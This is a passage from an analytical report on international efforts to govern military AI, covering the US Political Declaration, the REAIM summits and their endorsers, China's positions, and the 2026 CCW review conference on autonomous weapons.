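The group had planned to meet again in 2025, but by then Washington had a new president with other priorities. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on the private sector and largely left out how armed forces should use AI. Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, noted this in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published in Breaking Defense that November. They argued that the earlier work had been largely nonpartisan and urged the State Department to build on the declaration.

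The declaration is probably dormant. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in February 2026 that the United States was "stepping back from leadership", and suggested that the summits on responsible military AI take over some of the training and advice "previously done" under the declaration. Horowitz had promoted the declaration in office, so that wording carries some weight. The administration appears neither to have renounced the text nor to have reaffirmed it.

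The US policy behind the Declaration is also changing. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up national security agencies' use of AI and give the Pentagon ninety days to revise Directive 3000.09. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz finds more continuity than change, since the memorandum keeps commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, and an update was already expected. He adds that the outcome depends on the substance of the new directive, and that many people doubt this White House would carry out a policy of responsible use. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

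This matters abroad because the declaration is a version of American practice written for other states to adopt. If the United States loosens its own rules, its partners will be left with a standard that its main sponsor no longer meets, and they will have no legal grounds to complain. Jervis's warning that leaders cannot bind their successors also applies to promises among friendly states.

### The case for starting with states that agree

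The declaration's supporters can point first to how quickly it gained backing. A UN group in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, but it works by consensus, so any state can block it. At the end of 2024 it still had no agreed definition of the weapon. The State Department's text went from no other public supporters to 45 in nine months. A senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that disagreement in Geneva would continue but was no reason to stop "making progress where we can". The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Geneva group, because a text with no legal force and modest demands is bound to move faster than a treaty.

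Agreement on the basics also lets officials discuss practical problems. A government is very unlikely to describe the failures of its targeting software in front of a state it expects to fight, but it might do so among partners, who can learn from them. Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, said the United States itself could benefit from Ukraine's experience with AI in combat. Poorer states can work out rules for testing and training before they buy the systems, when the rules are easiest to adopt.

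Allies have another reason to cooperate that does not depend on China. They expect to fight together, so their systems have to work together. An American commander who relies on a Japanese program to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones needs to know how Japan tested it. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin recommend that allies share AI models and agree on technical standards, testing methods and policies for AI in weapons. This seems to be the most secure part of the case, because allies benefit even if no rival signs. But this is a benefit of military cooperation rather than arms control. An alliance whose AI works better is a more capable opponent, and Beijing may see common standards as one more reason to build up its own military AI.

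The most ambitious argument is that rules adopted among like-minded states eventually spread to everyone else. The usual authority is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, which describes three stages in the life of a norm. First, campaigners or governments persuade a few states to accept it. Once enough have done so, other states join in a cascade because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society, even without much pressure at home. Finally, people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point seldom comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Those states must include some, though not all, of the "critical" states, meaning those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose.

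The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the example that favours working with like-minded states. Canada and other willing governments, working with campaigners, gave up on consensus talks in Geneva and negotiated their own treaty. About 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997. Britain and France, which had both produced mines, began to support it in the middle of the year, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December. The United States never joined, but the treaty apparently affected its policy, since Presidents Obama and Biden both limited American use of these mines to the Korean peninsula.

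The declaration has 58 endorsers, about 30 per cent of the world's states, which is close to the suggested threshold. They include critical states such as the United States, Britain, France and South Korea, but reducing danger between rivals also requires China and Russia. Shaming is also less effective here than with mines, because photographs can show that a government has laid mines but not that it has failed to test software rigorously. Its commitments are also so modest that staying outside the declaration brings hardly any disgrace.

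The later history of the landmine ban is also a warning. Russia, which never joined the treaty, laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. The United States supplied Ukraine with anti-personnel mines in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, had accepted the ban for years while war seemed unlikely, but left the treaty when Russia became a direct threat. This suggests that a norm on military AI among like-minded states can last a long time in peace and still fail in relations with a rival, where it is most needed.

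### How little the endorsers had to change

Critics of the declaration doubt that it restrains anyone. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about agreements in general in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). States keep most of their agreements, and some scholars had concluded from this that enforcement matters little. The 1996 paper replied that most of these agreements are close to what Oye called harmony. It measures an agreement's depth by how much it changes what a state would otherwise have done. Deep agreements need enforcement, but states can comply perfectly with shallow ones that change almost nothing.

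By this measure the declaration is very shallow for the United States, which copied its own policy into it, and shallow for a state such as San Marino, which has no military AI to restrain. It may go deeper for a medium-sized army that is buying these systems and has no rules for them, and the working groups were most useful to governments in that position. If an endorser delayed or redesigned a weapon because it fell short of the declaration, even though the country's earlier rules would have allowed it, that would be clear evidence of depth.

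In a second article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom offer a better defence of small groups: starting with willing states can keep reluctant ones from weakening the rules. Suppose three states would accept foreign inspectors and ten others would only promise to test their systems. If all thirteen write the rules by consensus, they will get only the promise. If the three begin alone, they can have inspectors, and the others can join later on those terms.

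The State Department did nearly the opposite. It began with a somewhat more demanding text, found no public supporters, and softened it until dozens of states would sign, dropping the nuclear passage among other things. That was a reasonable way to get a broad coalition, but it gave up the main advantage of starting with a small one.

Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, makes a simpler objection in C4ISRNET. She writes that years of talks on autonomous weapons have shown that "allies talking to allies" does not deal with adversaries. Voluntary promises and exchanges of information are easiest between friends, but a crisis is most likely between states that distrust each other and need clear rules and open channels. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American research institute, reached a similar conclusion despite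 his very different politics. He praised the State Department's effort but noted that the countries whose military AI is most worrying were absent. The declaration has no equivalent of the 1972 naval rules, so it would not help American and Chinese operators whose drones met over the South China Sea.

### China's reasons for staying out

Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese security policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense in November 2023 that Chinese diplomacy still aimed to counter American efforts to set the standards for AI, especially for military uses. He said China often resists language about "responsible" practices because it considers responsibility politically charged and without objective meaning. He also said China prefers the talks in Geneva, where it can block a result. Marijan expects China to accept only non-binding texts on its own terms and thinks Russia would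 refuse even those.

Beijing's official documents put the case in more principled terms. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to the UN talks in Geneva, China urged major powers not to use it to pursue absolute military advantage. In October 2023, two weeks before Harris announced the declaration's first endorsers, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed exclusive groups and attempts to hold back other countries' technology, and called for rules made through the United Nations. The 2021 paper predates the declaration and the initiative does not name it, so reading either as a response to the declaration is an inference. But the complaint is easy to reconstruct, because the declaration sets standards for how carefully states use military AI without limiting how much advantage they may seek. Washington had also restricted sales of advanced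 chips to China four months before it launched the declaration. Beijing could see the two measures together as an attempt by the United States to keep its lead and have other states certify it as responsible.

China's objection to the word "responsible" is less convincing. In its own documents, China urges states to be prudent and responsible with military AI, and at the summit in The Hague it endorsed a separate call to action on "responsible" use, prepared by the hosts. It seems to have objected mainly to American authorship and to the prospect of Washington and its allies deciding which conduct counted as responsible. That would also explain why China did not join after the text was softened.

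American officials answered that they had invited every state, that the list went well beyond NATO, and that they were not trying to bypass the United Nations. These points are fair, and the revised declaration also lets endorsers change its measures or add new ones, so China could in principle have joined and argued for its own. But it would first have had to endorse a document based on the Pentagon's rules, and it would have been one state among several dozen American partners. The United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese text on those terms.

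## The summits on responsible military AI, and who signed

China and the United States endorsed the call to action from the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have met at two more REAIM summits since then. China did not endorse the text from Seoul in 2024, and neither country endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. None of the three texts is legally binding.

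| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Netherlands, with South Korea | South Korea, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore | Spain |
| States attending | 80 | More than 90 | 85 |
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsers | More than 50 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 later |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
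| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |
| Russia | Almost certainly did not endorse | Not invited | Absent |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | No mention | Included | No mention |

### The Hague

Some 2,000 people came to the first summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). In most of the 25 points in the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), endorsers either recognised a problem or invited somebody to study it. The closest they came to a promise about conduct was a statement that they would try to keep people "responsible and accountable" for the decisions their forces make with AI. They also invited states to write national strategies, and agreed that soldiers who use AI should understand its limits. They did not rule out any use of AI or define the term. In one point, they warned that adopting AI too early may cause accidental harm, but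 also that adopting it too late may leave a state at a military disadvantage, so a government could endorse the text and still race its rivals to adopt AI.

The Dutch hosts wanted a text that nearly everyone could accept. In *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), a letter to parliament that June, the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence wrote that they had achieved their aim of starting a worldwide conversation, because the endorsers included the two most important players in the field, the United States and China. They saw that conversation as a necessary step towards effective international rules. But Courthouse News reported that twenty of the states present had not signed by the end of the summit. Israel declined to sign, according to Ynet.

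Some accounts list Russia among the endorsers, almost certainly by mistake. The Dutch ministers singled out Washington and Beijing and did not mention Moscow. A Russian signature a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine would have been the summit's most surprising result, and they would hardly have left it out. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, omits China from the endorsers at both earlier summits, but China was absent from the list only at Seoul.

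### Seoul and the nuclear passage

The second summit drew more states and produced a somewhat firmer text. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporters in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). About 30 of the states present, including China, did not endorse the text, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. DW reported that the organisers left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. Their decision was understandable, but it means the summit provides no evidence about what Russia would have accepted.

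The Blueprint for Action, printed in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), lists the uses of AI that most need attention: weapons, software that supports combat decisions, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Endorsers affirmed that people can never transfer responsibility to machines, and they encouraged legal reviews and confidence-building measures. They also agreed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and development, which again left states free to develop military AI.

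Endorsers of the Blueprint also called it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons, a subject the State Department had removed from its Political Declaration a year earlier. China joined the ministerial discussion but did not support the text. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, by Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury, gives the nuclear passage as China's main reason.

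This is puzzling, because two months later Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The difference in wording may explain it. The presidents spoke only of the decision itself, while the Seoul passage also covers the actions that inform it, which could include using software to sort radar and satellite data for signs of an incoming attack. A government that wanted AI in its early-warning system could accept the narrower wording and refuse the wider one. Beijing may also have preferred to exchange such promises directly with Washington instead of endorsing a text that American allies had drafted. Both explanations are inferences, and both could be true.

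### A Coruña

Spain had planned to hold the third summit in the second half of 2025, but it took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. The organisers thought the Blueprint said too little about how to carry out its principles, so they wrote a more practical text. In the Pathways to Action, REAIM invites states to:

- name a senior official who is responsible for military AI across government;
- tie each system to the particular uses for which they have tested it, and put testing requirements into their purchasing rules;
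- keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents;
- give operators a period of structured training before they use a system in operations;
- make sure that software which advises commanders supports human judgement and does not replace it.

A separate passage on confidence-building measures is the most relevant to rivals. It covers exchanges of information about legal reviews, visits to each other's facilities, and lines of communication for a crisis. An American and a Chinese commander could use such a line if their drones collided. But all the measures are voluntary, visits would happen only where national security allows, and endorsers would only be "considering" the crisis lines.

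Other parts of the text are weaker than the advice its drafters had received. In 2023 the Dutch government set up a Global Commission of experts, which published its report in September 2025. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), found only two of the commission's five main recommendations in the Pathways. The document omits a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

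Only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the Pathways on the day. The number had reached 40 by late February, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now has 45 names, still well below the 61 at Seoul. Many reports still give 35. Twenty-four of the 45 are NATO members. The rest include Australia, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, but also Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal. India, Israel and Brazil are not on the list.

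Delegates told Reuters that the fall reflected tense relations between the United States and its European allies, and that some governments did not want to sign joint texts while they were unsure where those relations were heading. Harjani and Liu mention the fear, in the weeks before the summit, that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

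If the content put states off, future hosts could bring them back with a softer text, but redrafting would not resolve strains within an alliance. The evidence seems to favour the political explanation. The Pathways were already softened by many phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible", and many of their measures, including testing, training, legal reviews and audits, were already in the American declaration that many of the same governments had endorsed. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are also missing from the Spanish list, which fits the political explanation, although they may have had other reasons.

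### Why Washington and Beijing stayed out

Neither government appears to have publicly explained its decision at A Coruña. The closest the United States came was in October 2025, when it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had earlier supported. It warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", and said that deciding the future of AI at the United Nations would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Vestner and Cleobury conclude that the administration has no interest in building international norms. That explanation fits the American record better than an objection to the content of the Pathways, since much of it began as Pentagon policy.

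According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China's delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that states should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and support the role of the United Nations. He also said that China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces but would not join an arms race. The readout gives no reason for China's decision not to endorse the text.

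Much of the reasoning attributed to the two governments comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's committee in the city. Jin suggests that Washington feared for its technological lead and preferred to make rules in a small circle of allies. The fear is plausible, but the preference is hard to reconcile with the American refusal to sign a text that 24 of its NATO allies have endorsed. On China, Jin writes that "responsible use" is too vague, that the text does nothing to offset the advantages of states that moved early, and that China needs room to catch up. The complaint about vagueness is also hard to reconcile with China's endorsement of the Call to Action, which was vaguer. Because *Beijing Daily* is a party newspaper, Jin's guesses may indicate what Chinese officials think, but they are not official statements.

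Jin and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, both described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. That dilemma explains why the texts are weak better than it explains why some states refused to sign them, because a state that endorsed the Pathways would give up very little military capability and could legally abandon them at any time.

The Spanish text left out the nuclear passage, the only commitment that bore directly on nuclear war, and China still did not endorse it. This suggests that the passage was not China's only objection in 2024. Harjani and Liu find the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. Their explanation is too general, since the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all endorsed the Blueprint with the passage in it.

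### How much military power the endorsers represent

A count of signatures gives Malta the same weight as Germany. Comparing military spending roughly corrects for this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated world military spending in 2024 at $2,718 billion. The 45 endorsers spent about $725 billion of that, or 27 per cent. The twelve biggest spenders among them, from Germany at $88.5 billion down to the Netherlands at about $23 billion, spent about $577 billion, and the other 33 spent roughly $150 billion. The United States, which spent $997 billion, and China, which spent an estimated $314 billion, were not among the endorsers.

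| Group | Spending in 2024 | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| The 45 endorsers | about $725 billion | 27% |
| With China | about $1,039 billion | 38% |
| With the United States | about $1,722 billion | 63% |
| With both | about $2,036 billion | 75% |

European budgets have grown quickly since 2024, so the endorsers' share of world military spending is probably a little higher now. The United States, which did not sign, still spends more on its military than all 45 endorsers together. If it had signed, as it did in Seoul, the endorsers would have accounted for well over half of the world total.

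These figures cover whole defence budgets, including salaries, pensions and fuel, so they are a poor guide to how advanced each state's military AI is. Exchange rates also understate what China's budget buys, because soldiers and equipment cost less there. Russia would add only 5 or 6 percentage points, less than Germany and Britain together, although its restraint matters far more to European security than theirs does.

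The endorsers' share of military spending also doesn't show whether they fear each other. The Spanish list includes South Korea but not North Korea, Pakistan but not India, Morocco but not Algeria, and Ukraine but not Russia. The clearest exception is Greece and Türkiye, which have come close to war more than once, although both belong to NATO. An agreement between India and Pakistan on armed drones would cover countries with less than 4 per cent of world military spending, but it might do more to prevent a war than the other 44 signatures on the list.

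### What middle powers can do on their own

The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have been the main hosts so far. They are middle powers, states with capable armed forces and some diplomatic weight but without the reach of the United States or China. They now have to decide whether to go on without those two governments, the ones they most wanted to include.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that scaling back the REAIM summits until American policy settles would be a mistake. Armies in Ukraine, Gaza and elsewhere are already using AI, often with improvised rules or none, and UN talks move too slowly to help them. Middle powers started REAIM, so they can use it to share good practice and to train officials from poorer countries. Horowitz and Kahn would keep inviting Washington and Beijing but would not worry about how much either takes part. They accept that this makes a worldwide consensus less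 likely.

Harjani and Liu are more doubtful. They think REAIM still has a purpose, but they see little use in a fourth outcome document after three. They argue that unless the summits find practical ways to put limits into effect, states will keep seeking an advantage through AI and the danger to strategic stability will remain. Vestner and Cleobury add that it will be hard to spread norms when no major military power is strongly engaged and much of the world's AI comes from the United States. One could go further and argue that the summits take up the time of a small number of expert diplomats, who might do more good by pressing Washington and Beijing for one narrow agreement, such as a crisis line.

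The two sides are partly arguing about different aims. A Dutch or Singaporean army that tests its targeting software properly is less likely to kill civilians or its own soldiers, whether or not China does the same. Horowitz and Kahn are right that this benefit is worth having. But testing by such armies would do little to stop an American and a Chinese system from misreading each other, and becoming a good training programme would not make REAIM a success in arms control.

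Middle powers may have more influence as customers than as signatories. The Pathways call for states to write testing requirements into their purchasing rules, and the states that endorsed them buy a lot of American equipment. If several of these states refused to buy targeting software without test records and an audit trail, American companies would have a commercial reason to provide both, regardless of what their own government had endorsed. The buyers would have to act together, since a company can ignore one small customer. They would not have this influence over the Chinese companies that supply the Chinese army. A published contract with these terms would be better evidence that the Pathways had made a difference than more endorsements would be.

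In February, Harjani and Liu did not know whether there would be a fourth summit. Kenya, which co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the Pathways, now plans to hold it in April 2027. Kenya could ask each endorser whether it has named a responsible official and set up a system for reporting incidents. Both are easy to check, and neither would require a government to reveal anything about its weapons.

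### China's own organisation

China has been gathering support of its own, mostly among developing countries and mostly for cooperation on civilian AI. In July 2024, more than 140 states co-sponsored its UN resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capabilities. The resolution covered only non-military uses. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. The organization launched in July 2026.

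Chinese officials presented the proposal as a way to share technology and skills, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and coordinate national rules. They did not list military use among its purposes, and the organisation appears to be civilian. It therefore competes more with Western-led efforts on civilian AI than with REAIM. Poorer states may find the organisation more attractive than the summits, since access to models and training is more useful to them than principles for testing weapons they do not own.

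The line between civilian and military AI is not firm, however. Members that adopt Chinese models and technical standards in their ministries may later use them in their armed forces. Beijing does not keep the two subjects strictly apart either. Its 2023 initiative on AI governance is mainly about civilian AI but includes a sentence urging major powers to be prudent and responsible with military AI. If the organisation ever took up military AI, Washington could complain, as Beijing did about American-led rules, that a rival had set the terms before inviting others to join.

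## UN talks on autonomous weapons, where rivals hold a veto

The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel, Pakistan and Ukraine take part in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Rivals could ignore the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits by staying out, but they are already members of the Geneva talks. However, any member can block a decision there. In November 2026, thirteen years after governments took up the subject, Russia rejected a mandate containing the word "negotiate", and the United States also opposed a treaty.

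### The convention and its consensus rule

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though states dispute the exact definition. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth and would bind only the states that accepted it.

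The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. Any government can refuse to join a treaty, but a veto also lets it stop other governments from writing one in this forum. The veto applies to procedure too, so one state can hold up a whole conference by rejecting its agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted in Løvold (2026), *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, argues that consensus began as an aspiration and gradually became "a requirement without which action is impossible".

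Governments have reached agreements under this rule, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. But their most recent protocol dates from 2003 and deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions. Groups of willing states have twice banned a weapon outright through separate treaties, covering landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters of strict rules have also used the veto. In 2011, about fifty states, most of which preferred the full ban, blocked a US-backed CCW protocol that would have allowed many cluster munitions.

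### From 2014 to September 2026

Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has met since 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war, applies to autonomous weapons. In December 2021 many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the parties instead told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations document. SIPRI found that this mostly renewed the previous mandate. Three months later, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked the agenda of the group's next session, and the delegates had to meet informally.

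In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. In September 2025, on behalf of 42 countries, Brazil told the group that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Formal meetings were less productive, and the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks.

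The chair's draft of March 2026 described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description doesn't mention machine learning, so it could cover a ship's gun that has shot down missiles automatically for decades as well as a new drone that searches for tanks. Fitting the description would not by itself make a weapon illegal, because other parts of the draft dealt with what to forbid and what to regulate.

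The harder argument was over human control. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes a March session in which delegates stressed the need for strong rules to uphold it. The American delegation opposed the phrase "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care". The two phrases set different tests, because a commander who launches a drone after careful thought has exercised judgment even if nobody can call the drone back.

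The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That same day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, had reported diplomats' doubts that the experts would agree. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), criticized the report for leaving out some of the group's progress but considered it a sufficient foundation for a treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), was subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and events in November justified that doubt about the consensus.

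### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties had to choose the group's next mandate at a review conference from 16 to 20 November. Three proposals were on the table:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.
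- Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.
- The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a nonbinding instrument.

Before the conference could discuss any of them, it had to settle who could speak. On 12 and 13 November, Russia held up two smaller CCW meetings over the rights of observers, and both ended without adopting an agenda. Its main target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in "a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole session for observers would stop. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States and Britain also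 objected. Russia then blocked the review conference's agenda on its opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Delegates did reach the mandate later in the week, mostly behind closed doors. The fullest account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold plainly sympathizes with the supporters of a treaty, but records the changes in wording closely.

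| When | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
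| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept any negotiations. Some delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Whether or not the claim is true, a negotiator who claims to be unable to concede leaves the others to choose between conceding and ending the talks without an agreement. The majority made most of the concessions that night. Under a consensus rule, the state with the least to lose from failure has the most bargaining power, and Russia would have lost little if the conference had collapsed.

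The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist reports that it will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

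A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding one five years later. But that committee had to produce a convention, while the Geneva group may produce anything it can call an instrument. An instrument is still a small advance on the "possible measures" of the 2021 mandate. The United States also got less than it asked for, since the group has two years instead of five and can still recommend a protocol. However, the United States and Russia can each veto that recommendation, and could later veto the protocol itself.

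### What the main states want

The American position on a new treaty has hardened. In 2023 a State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that negotiating a treaty despite "fundamental divergences" was likely to fail. The spokesperson said the experts should first clarify how existing law applies, starting from a proposal by the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and could develop a formal treaty afterwards. In its 2024 submission, the United States described the group's "ultimate goal" as producing an instrument. By November 2026 it considered a new treaty unnecessary.

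Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes a working paper in which the United States gave its reasons for opposing a ban. It argued that states can adopt non-binding rules more quickly and update them as technology changes, whereas a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it. It also denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

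The last argument is somewhat persuasive, because a munition that recognises a military vehicle and steers towards it may kill fewer bystanders than an unguided shell. That is a good reason not to ban all autonomy in weapons, but most treaty supporters want to ban only some systems and regulate the rest. The argument about speed is less persuasive, because the same paper proposes taking five years to write a non-binding text, while the State Department rewrote its Political Declaration in nine months.

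Russia also holds that existing humanitarian law is enough. In a 2024 paper that Jurist cites, it argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests by consensus. Russia and Ukraine are both using drones with growing autonomy, so a strict rule would affect weapons that Russia needs in a current war. This probably explains its position better than any legal theory, although Russian diplomats do not say so.

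China's position is more favourable to a treaty in principle but depends on a very narrow definition. In a 2018 position paper, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it carries enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any stage of its operation;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings, and its abilities can grow beyond what humans expect.

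In 2022 China used much the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit. It called weapons acceptable if they stay under human control and humans can suspend them at any time. The ban would cover only weapons that meet all five conditions, so a drone that hunts for tanks without an operator would escape it if its crew could recall it, or if its software did not change during the mission. Few commanders would want a weapon that the ban covers, because they could not stop it or predict whom it would attack. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

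China can therefore support a ban while giving up almost nothing militarily. In Oye's terms this is close to harmony. A better defence of the definition is that a narrow ban could bring the major powers into a first treaty, which they could widen later, as governments did with the CCW's rules on mines in 1996. This defence would be more convincing if China accepted a ban on a weapon its army might otherwise buy.

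European governments share part of this difficulty. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed a two-tier approach in which states would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The first tier is about as undemanding as China's list, so the proposal's effect depends almost entirely on how strict the second-tier regulations are. France and Germany developed their ideas in a joint European paper on the "human element", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

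Britain has long been closer to the American view that existing law is sufficient. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Poland and the three Baltic states among the sponsors of draft articles that would restate and apply existing humanitarian law without adding much to it.

Treaty supporters want more specific prohibitions. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second ban would cover systems that China's list does not, because a weapon would not have to be unstoppable or rewrite its own behaviour to be prohibited.

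Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules in general, but only about 70 that have said they are ready to negotiate from the chair's text. Midway through the conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a treaty. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they are about three quarters of its members.

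### The votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote. Its resolutions on these subjects aren't binding, but the votes put governments' positions on record. The table gives results from the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament.

| Year | Subject | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
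| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164, 5, 8 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161, 3, 13 | For | Against | For or abstained |
| 2024 | Military AI | 165, 2, 6 | For | Against | For or abstained |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156, 5, 8 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | Military AI | Large majority for | Against | Against | For or abstained |
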